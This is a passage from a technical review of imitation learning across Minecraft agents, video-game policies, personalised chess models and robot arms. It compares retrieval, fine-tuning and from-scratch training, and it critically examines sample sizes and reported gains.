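GoUp won by building human knowledge of the tasks into its system. The team noticed that every task has the same outline: walk around, find the right place or thing, then do the job. A VPT model fine-tuned on the cave videos handled the walking. To find the right place or thing, the team labelled about 26,000 images by hand and trained networks to detect caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts handled most of the remaining steps, including fixed sequences of key presses for a house's pillars, walls and doors. This approach worked best on the waterfall and the house, where a person can specify the steps in advance. According to *BEDD*, the judges found that GoUp made waterfalls nearly as reliably as the humans but chose poor locations and took poor photographs.

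The voggite agent, mainly the work of Shu Ishida at Oxford, came third with a kind of behavioural cloning that needs less compute. Ishida ran all the demonstrations through VPT once, stored the resulting features, and trained a small policy on them, leaving VPT's weights unchanged. The training gave extra weight to rare but important actions. Ishida also hand-coded some rules about what should follow them, for example that the agent should climb down and find a view after pouring out the water. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, reports that the agent made a waterfall in many of its runs and built more consistently than the VPT baseline.

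UniTeam used retrieval and came second. It beat the fine-tuned baseline on all four tasks, by almost a full point on the cave task but only 0.13 on the waterfall task. Its lead of 0.07 over voggite is probably too small to mean much, since each agent appeared in only about 90 comparisons per task and many of those were draws. Neither agent came close to the two human players, who were members of the organising team.

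The contest was meant to encourage fine-tuning from human feedback. KAIROS and KABasalt, the two teams that fine-tuned using people's preferences between videos, finished just below the baseline, but both won research prizes, as did UniTeam.

### How the retrieval agent picks an action

Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space*, describe UniTeam's method, which needs no training on the task.

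1. **Encode the demonstrations.** VPT processes each recorded frame together with a memory of the 128 frames before it. Just before its final layers choose a key press and a mouse movement, it has condensed all this into a list of 1,024 numbers. The program stores that list, $z_i$, next to the action $a_i$ that the expert took.
2. **Wait.** The agent stands still for the first second of a game, so that VPT has some frames to condense.
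3. **Search.** The program computes the same kind of list, $z_t$, for the present moment and finds the closest stored one. It measures closeness by the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two lists:

$$i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert z_t - z_i \rVert_1$$

4. **Copy.** The agent performs the expert's action $a_{i^*}$, then the next action in the same recording, and so on. After each step the program compares the agent's new situation with the expert's situation at the same point in the recording.
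5. **Search again.** A new search starts if the distance rises above 0.35, or if the agent has followed one recording for 128 steps, about six seconds.

If the agent is copying an expert who ran across an open field and a tree blocks the agent's way, it keeps pressing the forward key, but its view stops changing while the recorded view moves on. The distance quickly passes 0.35 and the program looks for a better match. In the cave task, the average distance was 0.37 just before such a search and 0.17 just after. Searches that started because time had run out reduced it less, from 0.23 to 0.15.

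Copying a sequence of actions resembles executing an action chunk, except that the agent can cut the chunk short when it no longer fits the situation. The agent also follows one expert at a time, so it never blends a route round the left of a lake with a route round the right. But it can't shift an expert's movements if a wall has to start two blocks further to the left. This may be why UniTeam did best on the cave task, which is mostly walking, and only about average on the two building tasks.

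### The cave experiment

The contest compared complete entries that differed in many ways. Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2024) compared the methods directly in *Zero-Shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset*, but only on the cave task. They renamed their agent ZIP (Zero-shot Imitation Policy) and gave every method the first 100 of the 5,466 available demonstrations. Those 100 contain roughly 100 minutes of play.

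They fine-tuned all three sizes of VPT. They also trained a policy with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the policy learns by playing the game while a second network learns to tell its play from the experts'. All training ran on a single Tesla T4 graphics processor. ZIP's set-up time is the time taken to encode the demonstrations.

| Method | Games in which the agent found a cave | Set-up time |
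|---|---|---|
| ZIP (retrieval) | 43.3% ± 4.7 | 32 minutes |
| VPT, smallest, fine-tuned | 28.3% ± 10.3 | 108 minutes |
| VPT, medium, fine-tuned | 33.4% ± 4.7 | 135 minutes |
| VPT, largest, fine-tuned | 23.5% ± 15.5 | 212 minutes |
| GAIL | 0% | 347 minutes |

Retrieval found caves most often and took less than a third as long as the quickest fine-tuning run. GAIL never found one, even after Malato and colleagues trained it for 22 hours.

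One likely reason for the gap is that fine-tuning on 100 minutes of play did not change VPT's behaviour enough. In *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, an earlier version of the same work, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) watched videos of the fine-tuned agents and saw that they often began by chopping down trees, which is unrelated to finding a cave. STEVE-1 similarly tended to play like VPT instead of following its instructions. Retrieval avoids this problem because it uses VPT to compare situations, not to choose actions. Malato and colleagues expected that fine-tuning on the full set of cave demonstrations would have helped, but that training would have taken much longer.

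Retrieval saves time, but VPT still has to process every frame while the agent plays, and the library takes up memory. One hundred one-minute demonstrations contain 120,000 moments, each stored as 1,024 numbers. At four bytes per number, they take up about half a gigabyte, and all 5,466 demonstrations would need about 27 gigabytes.

### How far to trust the 43%

ZIP uses VPT's features to find similar situations, so it depends on the same pretraining as the fine-tuned agents. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using a pretrained model, and it does not show that retrieval works without a pretrained policy.

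It also lacks a policy trained from random weights by behavioural cloning on the 100 demonstrations, which would make it a three-way comparison. GAIL comes nearest because its policy started from scratch, but it is a different algorithm and used VPT to encode the images. The voggite approach, a small policy on frozen VPT features, is missing too, although it came within 0.07 of retrieval in the contest and also takes little compute to train.

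The measure of success is reasonable but indirect. The contest's rules required the agent to end the game while inside a cave. Malato and colleagues removed that action, partly because it occurs at most once per demonstration and a fine-tuned policy would probably never learn it. They instead counted a game as a success if an image classifier detected a cave in 100 consecutive frames, or five seconds. The classifier was right on 97.9% of its validation images, but its mistakes are unlikely to be random because a dark forest looks a lot like a cave. For this reason, the team also checked each game by hand in the 2023 version. The team chose the 20 test worlds itself to make sure that each had caves. This is sensible, since no method could succeed in a world without a cave, but it means that the developers of one method selected the test.

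The bigger problem is the small number of games. Three runs over 20 worlds make 60 games per method, so ZIP found a cave in about 26 games and the medium VPT in about 20. If the games were independent, the standard error on that ten-point difference would be about nine points, so the difference could easily be luck. Together, the three fine-tuned models found a cave in 28% of 180 games, which puts ZIP 15 points ahead with a standard error of about seven. So retrieval was probably better at this task with these demonstrations, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

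The 2023 version's results are another reason for caution. Retrieval succeeded 40% of the time, against 15%, 25% and 30% for the small, medium and large fine-tuned VPT models. The large model was the best of the three in that version but the worst in the 2024 version. An appendix to the 2023 version reports a 90% success rate for retrieval with the same number of demonstrations, more than double the main text's figure. It also reports that performance fell with one batch of 50 demonstrations and rose by 20% with a different 50, so the choice of recordings matters a lot.

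The 2023 abstract called retrieval "comparable to trained models", while the 2024 abstract says that it clearly wins, although its lead is similar in both versions. The earlier wording also had to cover six further tasks, with 100 new demonstrations each, where the results were mixed. Only retrieval killed spiders and zombies. It was about level with fine-tuning at gathering wheat seeds. At chopping a log, it lagged well behind with few demonstrations but nearly caught up when it had 100, which fits VPT's tendency to go to trees. The methods were practically indistinguishable at finding an ocean and digging a hole, the two tasks scored with MineCLIP.

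### Later tests on the same four tasks

No later study appears to have retrained both methods on the same demonstrations. The closest to a repeat is *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, which applies fixed criteria to the archived recordings of the 2022 entries. For example, an agent must enter a cave or ravine to pass the cave task. The recordings cover 11 worlds per task. The last column of the table shows results for the paper's own agent, Mirror, which played in the same worlds.

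| Task | Fine-tuned VPT | UniTeam (retrieval) | GoUp | Humans | Mirror (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 27% | 64% | 36% | 95% | 82% |
| Waterfall | 0% | 0% | 36% | 100% | 36% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% | 0% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% | 0% |

Retrieval is ahead on the cave task again, succeeding in seven of 11 worlds against three for fine-tuning. This supports the judges' verdict but isn't independent of it, because the agents and videos are the same. More importantly, both retrieval and fine-tuning failed in every world on the other three tasks, so the judges who preferred UniTeam to the baseline there were choosing between failures. The contest is therefore good evidence for retrieval on only one of the four tasks.

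Mirror's results suggest that retrieval had an advantage over fine-tuned VPT in particular, rather than over fine-tuning in general. Mirror starts from a general video model with 14 billion weights. The team trained it on the recordings of OpenAI's paid players, then fine-tuned it on the contest's videos, without their actions, to predict what an expert would see next. A much smaller inverse dynamics model, trained on five hours of its own play, turns the predicted images into actions. When the team trained this smaller model on recorded actions instead, the success rate rose to 91% on caves and 45% on waterfalls. So fine-tuning eventually beat the 2022 retrieval agent on the same demonstrations, but only with a far larger pretrained model.

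### Copying experts in simpler games

Researchers have also tried copying in games where no model like VPT exists. Malato and Hautamäki (2024), in *Online Adaptation for Enhancing Imitation Learning Policies*, tested ZIP on ten small 3D tasks, such as finding the exit of a maze, with 20 demonstrations each. The image encoder came from a GAIL run on the same game, so this is close to a comparison between retrieval and training from scratch. ZIP did well on nine tasks and failed on a two-step task in which the player has to pick up an object and put it next to another. Behavioural cloning did acceptably on some tasks and failed on others. Malato and Hautamäki suspect that copying needs many more demonstrations as tasks get more complex, because the library has to contain each situation at least once.

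They also tried combining the two methods. The program retrieves the $k$ most similar stored moments, counts how often the expert took each action in them, and adds those counts $c_t$ to the cloned policy's probabilities:

$$\alpha = k\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t) + c_t$$

The agent then picks an action with probability proportional to $\alpha$. Suppose $k$ is 10, the policy gives turning left a probability of 0.9, and eight of the ten retrieved experts turned right. Left then scores $9 + 2 = 11$ and right scores $1 + 8 = 9$, so the agent turns left 55% of the time instead of 90%. The combination matched or beat the cloned policy on every task. It helped least where the cloned policy gave high probability to wrong actions, and success there stayed below 10%.

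Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, tested a very simple version of this idea, a "Retrieve and Play" agent that finds the most similar moment in a few demonstrations of a new game and repeats the expert's action. On ProcGen, a set of simple video games, it compares raw images and uses no neural network. On Atari games, it describes the images with a small network trained on ordinary photographs. Across these games and some simulated robot tasks, it did as well as or better than large policies pretrained on many other games and tasks.

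Their full agent, REGENT, is a network pretrained to act with 19 retrieved moments in view. Its output is a mixture of the copied action and the network's own choice:

$$\pi = e^{-10d}\,\pi_{\text{copy}} + (1 - e^{-10d})\,\pi_\theta$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest stored moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the match is exact, REGENT simply copies the stored action. The copied action has a weight of 37% at a distance of 0.1 and less than 1% at 0.5, so the network takes over when no stored moment is close. In games that REGENT had never trained on, with as few as 10,000 recorded steps to retrieve from, it beat a larger pretrained policy called JAT, even after Sridhar and colleagues had fine-tuned JAT on demonstrations of the new game. JAT had a weaker starting point than VPT had in BASALT, because it had learned from other games with different pictures, controls and strategies,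 while VPT had trained on Minecraft itself.

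## Other games: an unseen video game and an individual chess player

Researchers who built on VPT adapted it to new tasks within Minecraft, the game it had learned from. NVIDIA and several universities instead pretrained NitroGen on video of more than a thousand games, then fine-tuned it on a game they had left out. Chess researchers fine-tuned Maia, a network that predicts the moves of typical human players, to predict the moves of one person.

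### Reading button presses off the screen

Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, often show a picture of their controller in a corner of their videos, with each button lighting up as they press it. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, collected 71,000 hours of such videos from 818 creators. VPT's labelling network had to infer actions from how the game responded, but here a program can read them off the screen:

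1. **Find the controller.** The program compares 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of common controllers and crops the region that matches best.
2. **Read it.** An image network takes two consecutive frames, places each joystick on an 11 × 11 grid and marks each button as pressed or not. The team trained it on 8 million artificial frames, which they made by drawing controllers with random button presses over game footage, so nobody had to label anything by hand.
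3. **Drop the idle stretches.** A policy trained on all the video did nothing too often, as early versions of VPT had. The team kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half of the time, which left 40,000 hours.
4. **Cover the controller.** The team masked the picture in the training video, because otherwise the policy could learn to copy the answer from the corner of the screen.

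On test recordings with known inputs, the program got 96% of button states right and explained 84% of the variation in joystick position. This test doesn't measure all the noise. For instance, players remap their buttons, so the same press can mean different things in two videos of the same game.

The policy has about 500 million weights. It takes a single frame and outputs a chunk of 16 actions. Adding earlier frames didn't help. Because the policy takes only one frame and no instructions, it can react but can't plan. Without fine-tuning, it completed between 38% and 62% of attempts, depending on the kind of game and task. The tasks, such as beating a boss or crossing an area, lasted a few minutes.

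### Two games left out of pretraining

To test transfer, Magne and colleagues pretrained NitroGen on every game in the dataset except one, then fine-tuned it on that game. They did this for two unnamed games. One is a roguelike, a type of game that generates new levels for every attempt, viewed from above at an angle. The other is a 3D action role-playing game. For comparison, they trained the same network from scratch on the same recordings with the same computing budget. The table shows their reported average share of each task completed.

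| Game and task | Recordings | Fine-tuned | From scratch | Gap in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | 60 hours | 53.0% | 48.1% | 4.9 | 10% |
| Roguelike | 120 hours | 65.6% | 57.8% | 7.8 | 13% |
| Roguelike | 240 hours | 81.0% | 76.0% | 5.0 | 7% |
| Action game, combat | 30 hours | 73.3% | 48.3% | 25.0 | 52% |
| Action game, navigation | 30 hours | 60.0% | 48.0% | 12.0 | 25% |
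| Action game, tasks specific to that game | 30 hours | 66.6% | 63.3% | 3.3 | 5% |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 52%" is the relative gain on combat. Gains elsewhere were much smaller, roughly as one would expect. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the pretraining hours and roguelikes only 5%. Fighting and walking look much the same in many 3D games, so a model can reuse those skills in a new game, but it has to learn a mechanic unique to one game from recordings of that game.

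Pretraining also reduces the number of recordings needed. If we interpolate linearly between the from-scratch results for the roguelike, fine-tuning on 60 hours does as well as training from scratch on about 90, and fine-tuning on 120 hours does as well as training from scratch on about 170. The 40,000 hours of pretraining therefore saved 30 to 50 hours of play, worth $600 to $1,000 per game at the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid its Minecraft players.

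These gaps are uncertain. The tests without fine-tuning used 15 attempts per game. If each percentage in the table also rests on 15 attempts, the 25-point gap in combat has a standard error of about 17 points, and the 3.3-point gap is smaller than the difference one attempt would make. The better evidence for fine-tuning is that it did better in all six comparisons.

As with VPT, the baseline may also be weaker than necessary, because a computing budget that is enough for fine-tuning may be too small for training from scratch. The network's image encoder, SigLIP 2, normally comes pretrained on captioned images. If the baseline kept those weights, it wasn't trained fully from scratch, and the comparison measures only the effect of pretraining on game video.

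The smallest dataset here, 30 hours, is still 540 times as long as the 20 recordings of a ball and a cup.

### A small network trained on one game

Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, took the opposite approach and trained a small policy for Quake, a 1996 first-person shooter. The policy has 11 million trainable weights on top of a frozen, pretrained image encoder and learned by behavioural cloning from 475 hours of recorded play. Processing all the images once would take an estimated 23 GPU-hours. Training the policy then took 3.3 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

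Malyshau compared the small policy with the released NitroGen, without fine-tuning NitroGen on Quake. The first level has 15 reference points along its route, numbered from 0. In two minutes, the small policy typically reached point 5 or 6 and NitroGen reached point 1. Neither ever finished the level.

This is weak evidence about the two designs. NitroGen played only five episodes, and because it outputs controller movements, Malyshau had to translate them into keyboard and mouse commands, and the translation left out the jump button. When both policies started from a position saved 30 seconds into the level, they got about equally far. The comparison does suggest that a general policy with no training on a game can lose to a cheap specialist trained on hundreds of hours of that game. A fairer test would fine-tune NitroGen on the same 475 hours.

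Malyshau also found that predicting the players' actions better didn't reliably lead to better play. Several changes, such as training for longer, improved predictions on held-out recordings without getting the policy further through the level. Prediction accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how well a policy plays, but it is a direct measure of performance for Maia, whose only task is prediction.

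### Predicting a move and finding the best one

A chess engine looks for the move most likely to win. Maia looks for the move a person would make. For a position $s$ and a possible move $a$:

$$a_{\text{engine}} = \arg\max_a \Pr(\text{win} \mid s, a), \qquad a_{\text{Maia}} = \arg\max_a \Pr(\text{a player at this level chooses } a \mid s)$$

If an average player doesn't notice that their queen is under attack, an engine that moves the queen to safety plays well but fails to predict the player's move. Maia's prediction is correct only if it also leaves the queen where it is.

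McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built Maia from the network design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and looks ahead through possible continuations. Maia learned by behavioural cloning from human games on the website Lichess and doesn't look ahead at all. There are nine versions, each trained on players within one band of ratings from 1100 to 1900. (The average rating on Lichess is about 1525, and a 200-point advantage means winning about 75% of the time.)

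They first tested whether a weakened engine could predict human moves. They limited the chess engine Stockfish to 15 different search depths and found that the strongest version was generally the best at predicting human moves, even those of weak players, so weakening an engine doesn't make its mistakes human. Maia predicted moves much better than any version of Stockfish, and each version of Maia did best on players near the rating it had trained on.

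The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the player made. It can't get close to 100%, because the same person may play different moves in the same position on different days. Most of the figures below are between 50% and 58%, and a gain of two percentage points is substantial.

The test positions come from real games, so a wrong prediction never changes the next position. This avoids compounding error, the main difficulty for robots and Minecraft agents.

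### Why chess is a clean test

A policy transferred to a new video game faces new images, new enemies and buttons that do different things. When it does badly, any of these could be the cause. In chess, the pieces, the rules and the list of possible moves never change, and the board shows the whole position. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) gives much the same reasons for using chess to model individual people.

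Everything Maia has learned about legal moves, common openings and typical mistakes carries over to a new player. Fine-tuning only has to teach it the player's style, meaning which of several plausible moves they prefer and which mistakes they tend to make. If fine-tuning fails, the cause must be too little data about the player or a poor training method. The gains are only a few percentage points, however, because the general model already predicts about half of the moves.

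### Thousands of games per player

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, fine-tuned Maia separately to 400 Lichess players. They updated all the network's layers because freezing any of them lowered accuracy. When testing, they left out each player's first five moves in every game, since players repeat their openings. Fine-tuning took 40 minutes per player on one V100 graphics processor. The table compares each personal model with the Maia version closest to the player's rating.

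| Player's games, at least | Median games in the training set | Nearest Maia | Fine-tuned Maia | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,176 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 2,432 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5,081 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 7,587 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 10,292 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 13,116 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

With about 1,000 games, fine-tuning made Maia's predictions worse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is plausible given their training schedule. Each run lasted 30,000 steps of about 250 positions. A game supplies roughly 40 positions, so with 1,176 training games from a player, each position would have been repeated about 160 times. The team had also chosen the learning rate using players with at least 10,000 games. Gentler fine-tuning might have worsened the predictions less.

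Later papers cite 5,000 games as the number needed for fine-tuning. The training sets in that group had a median of 2,432 games, so the real threshold may be about half the cited number.

Training from scratch did worse still. In early experiments on players with at least 10,000 games, starting from random weights instead of Maia's clearly lowered accuracy, and the drop grew with the number of retrained layers. This is the report's clearest case so far of pretrained weights helping with a very large number of demonstrations, though a single player's games still cover only a small part of chess.

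The personal models were still ahead by the 30th move, counting both sides, when only 0.02% of positions had appeared in the player's training data, so they had not just memorised openings. They also captured enough of a player's habits to identify that player. The team ran all 400 models on 100 games by one unnamed player and picked the model that predicted the most moves correctly. It was the right player's model 98% of the time, and 99% of the time when the team counted only serious mistakes.

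A simple bound explains how a small edge in accuracy can identify someone. Suppose each of $n$ models predicts a stranger's moves with probability $p \ge 0.5$ and its own player's with probability $p(1+\varepsilon)$. The right model then comes out on top with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of moves $m$ satisfies

$$m > \frac{24}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]$$

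For 400 players, accuracies of 50% and 55% ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) and 90% certainty, the bound gives about 19,900 moves, or 500 games. In practice 100 games were enough, so the bound is conservative.

Fine-tuning did not bring the same gains for grandmasters. McIlroy-Young and colleagues think this is because the strongest players mostly choose near-optimal moves, which ordinary engines already predict well.

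### From 5,000 games to 20

Playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done it. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, cut the requirement to 20 games with a method called Maia4All. It starts from Maia-2, a later version of Maia that replaces the separate networks with a single one. Maia-2 takes the player's level as an extra input, using a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each of 11 rating bands.

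The method has two stages. In the enrichment stage, the team chose 100 frequent players from each rating band, 1,100 in all, and gave each their own embedding. They then fine-tuned the whole network on up to about 2,500 games from each player. This required the network to respond to differences between individuals, whereas before it had only needed to tell rating bands apart.

In the second stage, a new player arrives with 20 games. A separate network, trained to recognise which of the 1,100 players made a set of moves, finds those whose play is most similar. The new player's embedding starts as a weighted average of theirs:

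$$e_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i \in \text{closest players}} w_i\, e_i$$

Training then adjusts only these 128 numbers to predict the new player's moves and leaves the rest of the network frozen. The 20 games contain about 800 positions, far too few to retune a whole network but enough to tune 128 numbers that start near good values.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 110 players outside the 1,100. The table shows move-matching accuracy.

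| Games by the new player | Maia-2, unadapted | Maia-2, fine-tuned directly | Maia4All, starting from the player's rating | Maia4All, starting from similar players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51.46% | 51.89% | 52.49% | 53.22% |
| 50 | 51.46% | 51.93% | 52.79% | 53.34% |
| 200 | 51.46% | 51.96% | 52.98% | 53.48% |
| 500 | 51.46% | 51.95% | 53.08% | 53.65% |

With 20 games, the total gain is 1.76 points. Direct fine-tuning provides 0.43, enriching the network on other individuals adds 0.60, and starting from similar players adds 0.73. These differences are small but unlikely to be noise, because the test covers 225,280 positions.

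Direct fine-tuning barely improves between 20 and 500 games. The network itself seems to be the limit, because it had learned to respond to ratings and had few ways to represent anything else about a player. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, found almost the same thing when they skipped the enrichment stage and tuned a new Maia-2 embedding for each of 16 famous players, including Fischer and Kasparov. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%.

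How much of the network to update depends on the amount of data. With 20 games, updating only the embedding gave 53.2%, and updating the whole network gave 53.0%. With 500 games, updating the whole network did better, at 54.0% against 53.7%.

Tang and colleagues describe their method as 250 times more data-efficient than the earlier one because it achieves roughly the same gain with 20 games as the earlier method did with 5,000. Both gains are about 1.8 points, but they come from different players and different base models. If the earlier models really trained on about 2,400 games, the ratio is closer to 120. Either way, the gain from 20 games is smaller than the five points gained for players with 40,000 games.

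Learning from 20 games also depends on many games by other people. The enrichment stage used up to 2.75 million of them, in addition to the games used to train Maia-2. This is pretraining again, on data chosen to resemble the final task. Tang and colleagues note that a field without such long personal records couldn't use the method.

Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*. They froze a chess model, added 32 sets of small weights that all players share, and described each player by 256 numbers that control how those sets are mixed. The method needs 100 games from a new player. These compact descriptions of style also worked outside board games. In Rocket League, a video game of football played with cars, the method identified the right player out of 2,000 in 87% of cases.

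Meanwhile, the general models have improved. *Chessformer* (2026) presents Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of human moves without adapting to individuals, compared with 55.9% for the best earlier model on the same test. Among other changes, Maia-3 also takes the preceding positions as input. Information that the older models lacked may explain some of what looked like personal style.

### From single moves to whole games

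Move-matching accuracy may miss part of a player's style. When Sogliuzzo and colleagues added a limited look-ahead search to their personal models, accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3%, but the models' overall mix of moves came closer to the players' own. The team warns that the search may just smooth the mix of moves, which would improve this second measure without capturing style any better.

Hanna had models imitating eight top players, including Magnus Carlsen, play complete games against each other, and compared these with real games between the players that the models had not trained on. The move predictor had learned from players of all levels, so it could not safely play on its own. At each turn, Hanna took its five most probable moves and used Stockfish to penalise the bad ones. A move that lost the equivalent of one pawn kept about 14% of its weight. Adjusting a single list of numbers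 per player mainly brought the share of wins, draws and losses closer to that in the real games, while re-ranking the five candidate moves for each player mainly improved the match in openings.

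## Toyota Research Institute's controlled comparison of pretrained and single-task robot policies

Several of the comparisons in games used only 15 to 60 test games per method, and their from-scratch baselines may have had too little training. A robot-arm study by Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's robotics and AI laboratory, mostly avoids both problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations and fine-tuned it separately on each test task. For each task, they also trained a policy from scratch on that task's recordings. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation. The journal version appeared in *Science Robotics*.

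Toyota calls a policy pretrained on many tasks a "large behavior model". Once fine-tuned, these models beat the single-task policies on average in every setting. Their lead was modest on familiar tasks in familiar surroundings and larger when the surroundings changed or the task was long and new.

### One network, two starting points

The test robot has two arms with grippers, mounted at a table, and up to six cameras. Its policy uses a transformer and follows the Diffusion Policy design. It takes camera images, the positions of the grippers and a written instruction, and predicts 16 actions covering 1.6 seconds. The robot carries out the first eight, and then the policy predicts again.

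The pretraining data came from four sources. Training drew on some of them far more often than their hours would suggest:

| Source | Hours | Share of hours | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's own robots, steered by people | 468 | 28% | 48% |
| Simulated robots, steered by people | 45 | 3% | 24% |
| Hand-held grippers, used without a robot | 32 | 2% | 5% |
| Other laboratories' robots, from Open X-Embodiment | 1,150 | 68% | 23% |

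The single-task policies use the same network as the pretrained policy, and both start from CLIP, an image encoder already trained on captioned pictures. "From scratch" here therefore means without any earlier robot data. The comparison measures the effect of the 1,700 hours of robot recordings, not the effect of pretrained vision.

Barreiros and colleagues trained the single-task baseline for more steps than the fine-tuned policies, with 100,000 versus 30,000 for real tasks and 25,000 versus 10,000 in simulation. NitroGen's developers had given both the same budget. The Toyota team used the same low learning rate for both, a fifteenth of the pretraining rate, and left other learning-rate schedules to future work, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap.

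### How many trials are enough

People who test their own robot policy can favour it without meaning to, for example by placing the cup a little more conveniently. The team took several precautions against this on the real robots:

- The person running a trial did not know which policy was in control.
- Each starting arrangement of objects went to every policy in turn, in random order, before the next arrangement came up.
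- A picture of the intended arrangement, laid over the live camera image, helped the operator put everything back in the same place.
- A second group of people marked about a quarter of the trials again. They disagreed with the first group about success in 2.3% of cases.

The team ran each policy 50 times on each real task and 200 times on each simulated task, under each set of conditions. They made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, because two policies that both succeed 98% of the time are difficult to rank.

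Fifty attempts sounds like a lot, and it is more than many robotics papers use. But Barreiros and colleagues calculate that after 50 rollouts the 95% confidence interval for a success rate is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide. A rough rule from standard statistics gives the smallest difference $\delta$ that a comparison will usually detect. Suppose both policies succeed about half the time, each has $n$ rollouts, and the test should find a true difference in four cases out of five while raising a false alarm in one out of 20. Then

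$$\delta \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Rollouts per policy | Example | Smallest difference usually detected |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | NitroGen, one game without fine-tuning | 52 points |
| 50 | Toyota, one real task | 28 points |
| 60 | One method in the Minecraft cave experiment | 26 points |
| 200 | Toyota, one simulated task | 14 points |
| 3,200 | Toyota, 16 simulated tasks together | 3.5 points |

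Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many rollouts. Toyota's experiment could therefore easily miss a 15-point advantage on a single real task, and its strongest evidence comes from results pooled over many tasks. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because they use too few rollouts.

The team compared success rates with a sequential version of Barnard's test, which goes through the outcomes in pairs and can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. They tightened the threshold when they compared more than two policies on a task. Three policies make three pairs, so they tested each pair at a false-alarm rate of 1.7% instead of 5%. They did not tighten it further for the number of tasks. If two policies were equally good on all 16 simulated tasks, the tests would still be expected to find a difference on about 0.3 tasks on average.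 In April 2026 the team released the outcome of each rollout as *Data from: A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* (2026), so other researchers can rerun the tests.

### Tasks from the pretraining data

The first set of tests used short tasks that were already in the pretraining data, 16 in simulation and three on real robots. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better than the single-task policy on three of the 16 simulated tasks and two of the three real ones. Most of the other tasks showed no statistically significant difference. With all tasks pooled, the fine-tuned policy was clearly better both in simulation and on the real robots.

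The pretrained policy did much less well without fine-tuning. In normal simulated conditions it beat the single-task policy on three tasks and lost to it on four, and the pooled results were level. On real robots it did not do significantly better on any task, and it was worse in three of the eight combinations of task and condition. The team saw in recordings that it often did a different task from the one in the instruction. Many of the simulated scenes look the same at the start whichever task the robot is supposed to do, so the policy can identify the task only from the instruction. Barreiros and colleagues partly attribute the errors to the small language network that processes the instructions. Fine-tuning on one task makes this much less of a problem because the policy then has only that task to do.

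Two tasks for which the paper gives exact success rates show how much the ranking can vary. In one, the robot puts a kiwi in the centre of the table, and in the other, it turns a mug the right way up. The team had 49 demonstrations of the kiwi task and 490 of the mug task, both in simulation and on real robots.

| Policy | Kiwi, simulated | Kiwi, real | Mug, simulated | Mug, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
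| Single-task, from scratch | 13.5% | 44% | 37.5% | 84% |
| Pretrained, no fine-tuning | 2% | 20% | 48.5% | 56% |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 9% | 82% | 46.5% | 88% |

On the real robot, fine-tuning nearly doubled the success rate with 49 demonstrations and raised it by four percentage points with 490. This is consistent with pretraining mainly making up for missing demonstrations, though the two tasks also differ in other ways. In simulation, the fine-tuned policy did slightly worse than the single-task policy on the same kiwi task, often standing still or going for the wrong object.

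Part of the gap between simulation and reality comes from the rules for ending an attempt. The simulator stops every attempt after a fixed time. On the real robots, the operator stopped only when the robot had succeeded, done something dangerous or stopped making progress. This helps policies that do the wrong thing before the right one, as pretrained policies tend to. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real recordings, success rates on the mug task fell to 46% for the single-task policy and 50% for the fine-tuned one, close to the simulated results. On the kiwi task, the fine-tuned policy still led by 70% to 20%, so the extra time doesn't explain its advantage there.

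### Changed lighting, objects and robots

A robot will eventually work under different lighting from that of the laboratory where it was trained. To measure how much this matters, the team repeated the simulated tests with different lighting, backgrounds, camera settings, colours and textures. These changes mostly affect how things look, and the tasks stay the same.

Success rates fell for most tasks, but they fell less for the fine-tuned policies. The fine-tuned policies now beat the single-task policies on 10 of the 16 simulated tasks, up from three, and the gap in the pooled results widened. A plausible reason is that the single-task policy was trained in only one kind of scene and can rely on any feature of it, such as a particular reflection on the plate. A policy pretrained in hundreds of settings is less likely to have learned to rely on such features, and fine-tuning it on about 196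 recordings apparently doesn't undo all of that advantage.

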